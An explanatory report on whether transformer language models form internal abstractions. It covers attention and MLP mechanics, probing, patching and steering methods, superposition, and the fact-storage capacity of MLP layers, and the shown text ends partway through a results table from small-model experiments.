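# Do transformers form internal abstractions? How attention and MLP layers could store higher-level features

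## What an abstraction inside a transformer would be

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text. Nobody labels nouns, cities or the rules of arithmetic for it, yet researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, report finding concepts, variables and rules inside transformers. To judge these reports, readers need some idea of what an abstraction inside a transformer would be and what would only look like one.

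In one kind of puzzle, a model reads "cat dog cat", "oil pig oil" and then "sun map", and has to complete the last group with "sun". The words are arbitrary and have almost certainly never appeared together before. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, 2,000 such puzzles, built from randomly drawn tokens and following the pattern ABA or ABB. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 95% right.

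Does the model hold the rule, or something shallower? One shallow method relies on facts about particular words. If "cat" only ever filled the A slot in training, a model could score well by associating "cat" with that slot and ignoring the pattern. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, built training sets with exactly this loophole. Small transformers with a vocabulary of only 100 such words did well on ordinary test puzzles and failed once the words swapped slots. Randomly drawn tokens close that loophole but leave others open. Copying whatever stood two places back also solves every ABA puzzle, and it is not obvious that a network doing so has a rule about sameness in any interesting sense. (Tokens that never occurred in training at all raise a separate problem: *To See the Unseen* (2026) traces much of the difficulty with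 them to their embeddings, the vectors that stand for them, which collapse during training.)

Some sceptics hold that all of a language model's skill is shallow in this way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject this view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They describe it as treating the model as an enormous word counter, which puts "dog" after "The best pet is a" because the string so often ends like that. They argue that a single model contains both crude and sophisticated mechanisms, and that the useful question is which kind the model uses on a given task. They also give a reason to expect abstractions from next-token training. A text may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as a famous landmark or as an orange bridge in San Francisco, in any of hundreds of languages, and much the same continuations fit all of these. Prediction is easier if every such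 description triggers the same internal state. This explains why training might produce abstractions but doesn't show that it does, and memorised word sequences reduce prediction error too.

An abstraction, then, is an internal state that stays the same across inputs sharing a concept, role or rule, and that later computation uses. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, put the first half of this into a formula:

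$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

Here $x$ is an input that carries the concept, $f(x)$ is the network's internal encoding of it, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of changes that preserve the concept, such as translating the prompt into French or turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. The formula does not cover the second half, use, which only experiments on the rest of the network can establish.

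### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. From then on every position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into scores for the next token. If $h$ stands for the residual stream before a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

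$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)\big)$$

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of everything earlier components wrote, and researchers can analyze that sum term by term. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer writes until a later layer deletes it. A component in layer 20 can therefore use a state written in layer 3.

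GPT-2 Small, the configuration that Li and Webb used, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position. Each layer has 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. The MLP neurons have twice as many weights as the attention heads.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head at position $t$ computes

$$\text{out}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\; W_O W_V\, h_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

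The softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's internal size, 64 in GPT-2 Small. The formula contains two maps. The head uses the first, made of the query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to compare the current position with each earlier one and give a high weight to good matches. It uses the second, made of the value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, to extract some of the information at the chosen position and set the form in which it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two maps are separable, so a head can select a position by one property and copy a different one.

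That separation is enough to compute a role. Suppose a head's query-key map matches identical words, and its value-output map passes on a word's place within its group but drops the word itself. In "cat dog cat", the third word matches the first, so the head writes "first place". In "dog cat cat", the third word matches the second, so the head writes "second place". The head would write the same two vectors for "oil pig oil" and "pig oil oil". Yang and colleagues propose that certain heads in the early layers of Llama3-70B work roughly like this. The attention patterns they measured largely fit this proposal, although the heads' outputs also kept some trace of the particular words.

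An MLP layer works on each position by itself. Its standard form is a matrix, a simple nonlinear function and another matrix, which comes to the same thing as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot h + b_i)\; w_{\text{out},i}$$

Neuron $i$ in an MLP layer compares the residual stream with its input vector $w_{\text{in},i}$ to get a single number, then adds that multiple of its output vector $w_{\text{out},i}$ to the stream. If the activation function $\sigma$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the neuron adds nothing unless the match is good enough. The layer also adds a constant vector. The weights thus store many pairs, each with a pattern to match and a vector to add. These pairs stay fixed after training, and only the number multiplying each output vector changes with the input.

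Many current models use a gated version instead. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists Llama and OLMo as users of the SwiGLU form and Gemma as a user of a close relative. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors and multiplies their readings:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot h)\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot h)\; w_{\text{out},i}$$

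Swish$(z)$ is near zero for strongly negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) gives the whole layer as $W_o[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g h)\odot W_u h]$, where SiLU is another name for Swish and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Gating makes single neurons harder to interpret because, when the gate is open, the other factor, from $W_u h$, can be positive or negative. The same neuron can therefore add or subtract its output vector, and the two cases may mean different things.

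### Features, directions and crowded neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a model is said to represent, such as the text being in French or a word filling role A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word for structures that both predict a concept and affect behaviour associated with it. "Abstraction" has a similar meaning in this report, though "feature" is often used more loosely elsewhere.

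Most work assumes that a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed vector $\phi$ in activation space. The feature's strength on a given input is how far the activation $h$ extends along that vector, $\phi\cdot h$. Under this assumption, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i$. The assumption makes features easy to measure and change, and it works for many concepts. Barez and colleagues collect counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces, and conclude that the assumption is a useful approximation but not a universal law.

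The directions worth examining depend on the part of the transformer. Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a natural unit. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the outputs unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect its 768 coordinates to be individually meaningful.

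Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions or neurons. A space of 768 dimensions can fit only 768 exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, which interfere somewhat when several are active together. Transformers seem to be under strong pressure to use superposition. By the end of GPT-2 Small, the neurons that have written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions 48 to 1, and Elhage and colleagues put the ratio at 100 to 1 halfway through a 50-layer model.

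A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to inputs that seem unrelated. Superposition would produce such neurons, since features that share space must share neurons, but finding them does not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some neurons are still useful units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

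### Reading and changing activations

In the puzzle, the activation at the third word of an example, such as the second "cat" in "cat dog cat", might record that this word fills role A. Researchers have four main ways to check a guess like that.

Most studies start with probing because it takes little compute. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a property from activations. It computes $w\cdot h + b$ and adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples. If it predicts the role correctly on new puzzles, the activation contains information about the role. Li and Webb applied probes to their 12-layer transformer at the last position of the puzzle, training them on puzzles with one rule and testing them on puzzles with the other. In the first five layers the probes tracked which word held which role, whatever the rule, and in the last five they tracked which word was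 the right answer. These results are much more informative than a single accuracy figure, because a probe that had learned the answer would fail the switch of rule in the early layers, and a probe for roles would fail it in the late ones.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes. Yang and colleagues ranked the attention heads of Llama3-70B by their apparent part in the puzzle and ablated them in that order. The probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero. When they ablated the lowest-ranked heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them to do similar damage. The control matters, since breaking enough of any network ruins any task. A researcher can also ablate a single direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

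$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If $w$ is the direction a probe found, subtracting it tests whether the model depends on the information the probe detected. A drop in performance suggests that it does, provided the subtraction removed nothing else important. The absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because another part of the network may supply the same information.

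Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, a researcher can save the activation at the third word of "dog cat cat" in one prompt, then use it to overwrite the activation at the third word of "cat dog cat" in a second prompt, which ends in "sun map". The third word is "cat" in both runs, so any change in the output must come from something other than the word's identity. If the scores shift from "sun" towards "map", the answer under the ABB pattern, the activation carried the word's role. Yang and colleagues found such a shift in experiments of this kind, in early layers and mostly at the last word of each example. Of the four methods, this one suits the question of abstraction best, because the researcher can choose exactly which property differs between the two inputs.

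In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Li and Webb averaged the activation at the third word over 1,000 ABA puzzles and over 1,000 ABB puzzles made from the same words, then added the difference between the averages during ABA puzzles with new words. Models whose training words could fill either role switched to the exact answer ABB would require in 98% of cases. The rate was near zero for models trained with the loophole described earlier, where every word kept one role throughout, even though these models also scored close to the maximum on ordinary test puzzles. Models with similar test scores can therefore differ internally in the way the opening question supposes. However, the near-zero rate is evidence only against this vector at this position, and a model could hold the rule in some other form.

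Successful steering is also imperfect evidence. Barez and colleagues note that an added vector can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use.

### What to ask of a result

To test whether a state stays the same when surface details change, researchers usually vary everything except the concept. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses two vocabularies with no word in common, so that the pattern ABBA appears as "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. Its probes use patterns of equal length, because length alone would otherwise identify some of them. In practice, invariance is a matter of degree. Exact invariance, $f(t(x)) = f(x)$, would give a similarity of 1 between vectors for the same concept. Opiełka and colleagues extracted vectors for concepts such as "antonym"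 from Llama 3.1 models and found an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 when the format changed from open questions to multiple choice.

A probe cannot show whether the model uses an internal state. Suppose the residual stream consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the rest of the network computes its answer from $x_1$ alone. If $x_2$ happens to be 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for present-tense ones, a probe can read the tense with perfect accuracy, even though setting $x_2$ to zero everywhere would not change any answer.

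Real networks behave like this too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information had come from the pretrained word embeddings. When training started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for this design dropped to about 61%. These were recurrent networks and simple word-summing models, not transformers, but the argument doesn't depend on the architecture. A transformer's residual stream seems, if anything, especially likely to carry unused information, because it keeps whatever no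 layer deletes.

To fit the definition of an abstraction, a state must be both invariant and causal. A state can also be causal without being invariant. Opiełka and colleagues first looked for concepts in function vectors. Other researchers had built these vectors from the outputs of the attention heads with the largest patching effects, and adding one to another prompt makes a model perform a task. The vectors had strong causal effects but poor invariance: those for antonym and category questions clustered together when both were in multiple-choice form. Different heads had outputs that tracked the concept across formats, but adding their vectors to a prompt with no examples had a much weaker effect.

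One test of whether an internal state is an abstraction is whether several tasks use it. On three-word puzzles, "this word fills role A" and "copy from two places back" lead to the same answers, so a state could pass every test on this one task and still be a copying offset. Tasks with other spacings, or with no repeated words, would distinguish the two. The evidence has to come from a single model. Li and Webb found similar mechanisms in a second task, linking names to attributes, but they trained separate networks for it. Their finding is evidence about what training tends to produce, but it doesn't show whether one network would use the same mechanism for both tasks.

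Finally, a finding should beat a null baseline, which is the score the same method gets where there is no learned structure to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using what was then the standard analysis. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an early transformer, with random weights and no training. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe on the model's activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. This is probably because random layers scramble the words' embeddings without erasing the differences between them, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

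Results from a trained network should be compared with results from the same architecture, data and method, but with the weights randomised. A comparison with guessing would miss apparent structure that the method also finds in a random network. For probes, Barez and colleagues recommend a different control, which assigns random labels to the inputs and subtracts the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. This guards against a probe flexible enough to memorise its training examples. Experiments that intervene on the network need such checks too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which searches for circuits, and attempts to match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

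## What MLP weights could store, in theory

Each neuron in an MLP layer pairs a pattern to match with a vector to add, so the layer already works a little like a memory. Storing only one fact per neuron would be wasteful. A neuron in GPT-2 Small has 1,536 weights, half for reading and half for writing, whereas picking one answer out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of information. Theorists have therefore looked for ways to spread many facts over the same weights. Their results matter because the more a layer can hold as a plain lookup table, the weaker a correct answer is as evidence of abstraction.

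### A memory in one matrix

The simplest scheme needs only a matrix. Each fact becomes a pair of vectors, a key $k_j$ standing for, say, "France" and a value $v_j$ standing for "Paris". The memory is the sum of the value-times-key products for all $F$ facts:

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{F} v_j k_j^{\top}$$

Researchers call this an associative memory, or a Hebbian one, after Donald Hebb's idea that the brain strengthens connections between cells that are active together. Every product is a full-sized matrix, so all the facts share all the entries. To query the memory, multiply it by a key of length 1:

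$$W k_i = v_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (k_j\cdot k_i)\, v_j$$

The output is the right value plus interference from every other fact, in proportion to how much that fact's key overlaps with the query. The interference would vanish if the keys were all perpendicular, but storing more than $d$ facts in $d$ dimensions requires keys that are only nearly perpendicular. Like much theoretical work, *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) gets such keys by assuming that embeddings are random vectors in a high-dimensional space. The paper also writes attention matrices as sums of this kind, so the scheme isn't limited to MLP layers.

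To turn the output into an answer, compare it with every candidate value by dot product and take the highest score, much as a transformer's final matrix does with tokens. Suppose all keys and values are random unit vectors in 100 dimensions. Two such vectors have a dot product that averages zero and typically varies by $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The right value scores about 1. A rival value $v_r$, which belongs to some other key $k_r$, scores

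$$v_r\cdot W k_i = v_r\cdot v_i + k_r\cdot k_i + \sum_{j\neq i,r}(v_r\cdot v_j)(k_j\cdot k_i)$$

Each of the first two terms has a variance of 1/100, and each of the remaining $F-2$ terms has a variance of 1/10,000. With 100 facts, the rival's score has a standard deviation of about 0.17. The best of the 99 rivals usually reaches about 0.4, so the right value scores highest by a wide margin. With 1,000 facts, the standard deviation is 0.35, and the best of the 999 rivals typically scores around 1.1. The right value's score varies by about 0.3 on either side of 1, so the memory gives a wrong answer more often than not.

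In general, the limit comes when $F \log F$ is about as large as $d^2$, the number of entries in the matrix. The width of the residual stream therefore determines the capacity. A second matrix after the first doesn't raise it, because the product of the two is another matrix with the same input and output size.

Real keys also have parts in common, which causes another kind of failure. Suppose Anna comes from Rome and works in Oslo, while Ben comes from Oslo and works in Rome. Let each key be the sum of a person vector and a relation vector, rescaled to length 1, with all four vectors perpendicular to each other. The query "Anna comes from" has an overlap of 1 with its own key, ½ with "Anna works in" and "Ben comes from", and 0 with "Ben works in". Rome scores 1 and Oslo scores ½ + ½, so they tie. No other matrix can get all four right. A matrix adds separate contributions from the person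 and the relation, so Rome's total lead over Oslo must be the same for the two questions whose answer is Rome as for the two whose answer is Oslo. But if all four answers were correct, the first total would be positive and the second negative.

### What a hidden layer adds

A nonlinear hidden layer removes both limits. The obvious design has one neuron per key, with a threshold high enough that the neuron for "Anna comes from" stays inactive for keys that only half match. Wang and Sato use this design in their model's MLP layer, with one neuron per word of the vocabulary, and each neuron's output vector encodes the log-probability of every possible next word. Geva and colleagues had earlier measured what single neurons in trained MLP layers respond to, and described the layers as key–value memories of roughly this kind. In this design, however, the number of facts can grow no faster than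 the number of neurons, and most of each neuron's weights are wasted.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a much denser scheme that needs no training. It starts from a fact set: $F$ keys, $F$ values, and any assignment $f$ of values to keys, however arbitrary. The MLP layer stores the set if every key retrieves its own value ahead of all others:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(k_i)\cdot v_{f(i)} > \mathrm{MLP}(k_i)\cdot v_j \quad\text{for all } j\neq f(i)$$

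The gap between the two sides is the margin for that fact and that rival.

Next comes the hidden layer, with $m$ units. Two matrices of random numbers, $A$ and $G$, each take $m$ readings of the input, and the layer multiplies the readings in pairs, $\phi(x) = Ax \odot Gx$. This is the gated form that many current models use, with the Swish function left out. Nothing in $A$ or $G$ depends on the facts. All the knowledge goes into the output weights, for which there is a closed formula:

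$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_{f(i)}\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$$

This is the associative memory again, with $\phi(k_i)$ in place of $k_i$. On an input $x$, the layer adds up the stored values, weighting each by $\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(x)$. Because each hidden unit multiplies two random readings, this weight is approximately proportional to $(k_i\cdot x)^2$, the square of the ordinary overlap. Squaring helps because it shrinks partial matches more than full ones. In the Anna and Ben example, Rome would still score 1, but Oslo would score only ¼ + ¼ = ½.

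The approximation improves as the hidden layer gets wider. For keys and values that point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

for some constant $C$. The margin stays positive as long as $md$, which is proportional to the number of parameters, grows in line with $F\log F$. Unlike the single matrix, the layer can therefore hold more facts simply by having more hidden units. No scheme could grow more slowly in its demand for parameters if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. There are $F^F$ ways to assign $F$ values to $F$ keys, and specifying one of them takes $F\log_2 F$ bits. (The construction treats its parameters as exact real numbers. With limited precision, the total number of bits picks up another logarithmic factor.)

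The proof assumes that embeddings point in random directions, but the embeddings of real language models cluster. Garcia and colleagues extend the bound to arbitrary embeddings by adding penalties for clustered keys, clustered values, and cases where the facts a query wrongly activates are also the ones whose values are easiest to confuse. If these penalties double the interference relative to the signal, the layer needs four times as many parameters.

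Inside a transformer, the MLP layer also receives noisy keys, because an attention head has to retrieve them. Garcia and colleagues studied this using sequences with one key hidden among junk tokens, followed by a query token, after which the model had to output the key's value. Adding junk tokens made the keys noisier. They put an MLP layer trained to store the facts behind a frozen attention layer and varied the MLP layer's width. The MLP layer alone recalled every fact as soon as all margins were positive, but the whole block kept making mistakes until the margins were well above zero. They then froze constructed MLP layers inside one-layer transformers and trained the rest of each network on the task. The number of facts stored grew with the number of parameters at the predicted rate. The best version of the construction, which fits its matrices to the particular keys and values, needed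 at most three times as many parameters as MLP layers trained by gradient descent.

In a final experiment, Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on invented book–author facts, using a frozen MLP layer that already stored them. To change 10% of the facts, they replaced that layer with one storing the revised list and retrained nothing. The edited model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines correct new answers, undisturbed old ones and success on paraphrased prompts, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. This is strong causal evidence about where this transformer stores its facts, but the researchers had put the facts there themselves, which no one does for pretrained models.

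The title of the paper refers to a more general theorem that any MLP layer of this type, trained or not, equals a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for correlations between hidden units. The theorem is true because if $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$, then summing the products $y_i\phi(x_i)^{\top}$ and undoing the correlations gives back $B$. Since this also holds for random weights, it cannot be evidence that a trained layer has learned facts in this way.

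### Capacity in trained models

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much transformers store when the storage scheme is learned in training. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, which makes the information easy to count. Specifying one of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits, and all five attributes together take about 47 bits per person. Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when training included each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it included each fact 100 times.

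These figures are for clean data. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the drop to a factor of two.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed even the sentence structure by training on sequences of random tokens, so there was nothing to learn except the data itself. They measured how many bits the trained model saves when encoding that data, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision went unused. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits, which looks too narrow because *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports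 only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a random-label test modelled on the one by Morris and colleagues. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the data and the training, but in all three studies capacity grows roughly in proportion to model size.

Garcia and colleagues' construction predicts the same proportionality, and they present it as an explanation of the measurements. It may be the right explanation, but the agreement is weak evidence because any scheme that consistently uses a fixed fraction of the bits in each weight would also produce this proportionality. The measurements also cover whole models, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that with 1,000 repetitions even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter. Attention matrices can evidently store facts too, so measured capacity can't show which component holds a given fact.

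At 2 bits per weight, facts could far outnumber neurons. The 1,536 weights of one GPT-2 Small neuron would hold about 3,000 bits, enough for 300 facts of ten bits each. If MLP layers store anywhere near that much, they can't be using one neuron per fact. But they don't necessarily represent more features than they have neurons, because a fact can be a combination of features that other facts also use.

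### Fitting many features into few dimensions

How many features can superposition fit into a given number of dimensions? For two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the chance that they overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $n$ vectors has fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so a set in which no pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$ must exist whenever

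$$n \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so this guarantees about 2,200 directions if overlaps of up to 0.2 are tolerable, and about 32 million if overlaps of up to 0.3 are. Doubling the dimensions squares these figures.

However, small overlaps add up when many features are active at once, because a dot product that reads one feature's strength from the stream also picks up a little of every other active feature. With $z$ others active at strength 1, in random directions, the error is typically about $\sqrt{z/d}$. For 30 active features in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.2, which is tolerable. With 768 active features, the error is as large as the signal. Inactive features add no error, so superposition suits features that are rarely active, such as those for chess openings or bird species.

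In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off by training small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones, with their directions at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept all five, with their directions spread like the corners of a pentagon.

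In that experiment the network only had to store features and read them back. Computing with features in superposition is harder. *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, a post that Linda Linsefors co-wrote, examines a layered network that has to run $T$ small independent circuits, each $c$ neurons wide, in layers of $m$ neurons, with at most $z$ circuits active on any input. The circuits need more neurons than the network has, so they must share. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number that fits is

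$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{m^2}{z^2c^2}$$

whereas the number of features that the same layer could merely store grows exponentially with $m$.

An inactive feature adds nothing to the stream, but an inactive circuit's weights are still there and transform any signal that reaches them. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones that share neurons with them, and some of the transformed signal returns to the active circuits in the next layer as noise. This feedback starts only at the second layer, so toy models with a single layer of computation don't show the worst of the noise. The construction limits the noise by giving each circuit only a small fraction of the neurons and by using the flat part of the ReLU function, where small disturbances have no effect.

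A single MLP layer can compute many more features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* constructs a layer that takes $m$ true-or-false features and computes, with a small error, whether both features in each pair are true. The layer needs on the order of $m^{2/3}$ neurons, times logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, there are about 500,000 pairs, while $m^{2/3}$ is 100. The construction also works when the input features are in superposition.

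### Are MLP neurons in superposition?

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not among its MLP neurons. The claim covers only well-trained models working close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

Part of the case is that the stream needs compression far more, since the neurons of all twelve layers in GPT-2 Small write to the same 768 dimensions. This strongly supports the first half of the claim. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe a likely drawback of this compression. Even if researchers had a perfect list of features, passing them through the narrow stream would create connections between unrelated features. But Turner and colleagues also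 assume superposition among neurons, and the stream's width doesn't rule it out. An MLP layer with 3,072 neurons could have more than 3,072 useful things to compute.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise. The formulas in the circuits post allow a rough check. Take circuits of four neurons in a layer of 3,072. If every circuit must give the right output on every input, sharing neurons beats giving each circuit its own only when about ten or fewer circuits are active at once. If errors only have to be small on average, the limit is in the hundreds. According to the post, about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at any time, which would be enough for some 150 four-neuron circuits without sharing. So the noise argument is convincing for a network that must not make mistakes, but much less so for a language model, which can tolerate a slightly wrong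 probability occasionally. These are estimates for one construction, which has no residual stream, and another design might do better.

A network could use some of its neurons to correct errors. Two ReLU neurons together can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is flat below 0 and above 1, so small disturbances in those ranges don't change the output. Linsefors thinks that such correction is probably not worth the extra neurons, but this judgment is the least secure step of the argument. The earlier post concludes that the same trick needn't be inefficient, because some circuits may be easier to build from the combined function than from plain ReLU.

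The only direct measurement on Linsefors's list comes from VPD, a method from the company Goodfire that breaks a model's weights down into subcomponents. The decomposition had fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. If the subcomponents correspond to the computations the MLP layers perform, then the layers are not fitting in more computations than they have neurons. But the count could also be low because the method merged several rare computations into one or missed them, so its reliability depends on how well the method works on networks whose computations are known in advance.

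*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some independent support for Linsefors's claim. It found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Polysemantic neurons would not refute the claim, because they can arise without superposition.

Linsefors takes up the objection that MLP layers store hundreds of facts per neuron. A layer could store that many in at least two ways. It could combine general-purpose neurons, say one for French things and one for capital cities, so that their contributions add up to "Paris". Or it could work like the memory of Garcia and colleagues, whose hidden layer gives each of $F$ keys its own pattern across $m$ units even when $F$ is much larger than $m$. This is an efficient form of superposition among MLP neurons, but the task is easy because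 only one key is active at a time and the result doesn't have to pass through further layers of shared circuits. Linsefors's noise argument has little force against such lookups. It seems strongest for long computations in which many circuits run in parallel.

### From possible storage to learned abstraction

A construction shows that some setting of the weights would work, but training may find a different one, and there are signs that it does. For the same number of facts, the best construction of Garcia and colleagues needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a standalone MLP layer trained by gradient descent, so the trained layers must store facts more efficiently than the formula does. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* makes a more direct comparison, between a network designed by hand to recognise valid pairs of first and last names and one trained on the same task.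 The trained network used the handcrafted mechanism only in part. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), a blog post about the construction, Garcia and colleagues point out that someone who builds a memory from a formula can understand exactly how it stores the facts. This is true of the memories they built, but for a pretrained model, researchers would still have to show that its weights resemble the formula, which the paper lists as future work.

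Even a confirmed memory would not be an abstraction. Under the recall condition, each key is a separate item with an arbitrary answer, so a layer can satisfy it without representing anything the items have in common. The construction works best when keys are far apart, whereas an abstraction maps different inputs to the same state. A memory and an abstraction can work together if earlier layers turn "France", "la France" and "the country west of Germany" into nearly the same key and the MLP layer then looks up the country's capital. In that case the abstraction is in the key, and retrieving the stored fact is one of its uses. Capacity results don't address why training would produce such a key, which is a question for theories of how concept directions are learned.

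Limited capacity does favour shared structure. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the city where a person works depends entirely on the employer. A model could store the city separately for each of several million people, or it could store 263 employer–city pairs once and retrieve the employer first. The second method saves many bits, but it needs an internal state for the employer that later computation can use. Morris and colleagues found a broader pattern of this kind in models trained on real text. The models memorised passages until their capacity was full. As the datasets grew beyond that point, the models held less information about individual passages and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues inferred this from the models' predictions alone, so it remains open which internal states, if any, carried the general patterns.

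## Small models trained from scratch on known rules

Theory leaves open which of the possible solutions training will find. This is hard to study in pretrained language models because nobody can search all of a model's training text for hints that might have let it answer without using the rule. Researchers who train a small network themselves avoid this problem by writing the rule and generating every training example from it. They can then build a test on which the rule and a suspected shortcut give different answers. If the result is ambiguous, they can change one property of the data and train again.

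### What makes a network learn the rule

Li and Webb used this freedom to study what kind of data a network needs to form an internal state for a rule. Their puzzles are shorter versions of the ABA and ABB puzzles described earlier. Each has one worked example followed by a two-word query, as in "cat dog cat sun map".

They first worked out how their transformers solve the task. They patched activations between prompts whose examples ended in the same word but followed different rules. At the third word, most of the effect came from three attention heads in the first layer. These heads worked much like the role-finding head sketched earlier, and their outputs were similar for all examples of one rule, regardless of the words. At the end of the prompt, the network kept the two query words in separate subspaces, one for each role. Later layers rotated these subspaces under one rule but not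 the other, so that the right word ended up where it determines the output.

Li and Webb's main measure is the flip rate, the share of puzzles on which the steering described earlier, applied in every layer at once, makes the network give exactly the answer the opposite rule requires. The test puzzles use new words, so the added vector can't contain the answer. A high flip rate therefore requires that different words share a state and that later layers use it.

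Li and Webb varied four kinds of diversity in the training data. They measured each network's flip rate when its accuracy on new puzzles first reached 95%, or at the end of training if it never did.

| What they varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training puzzles | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
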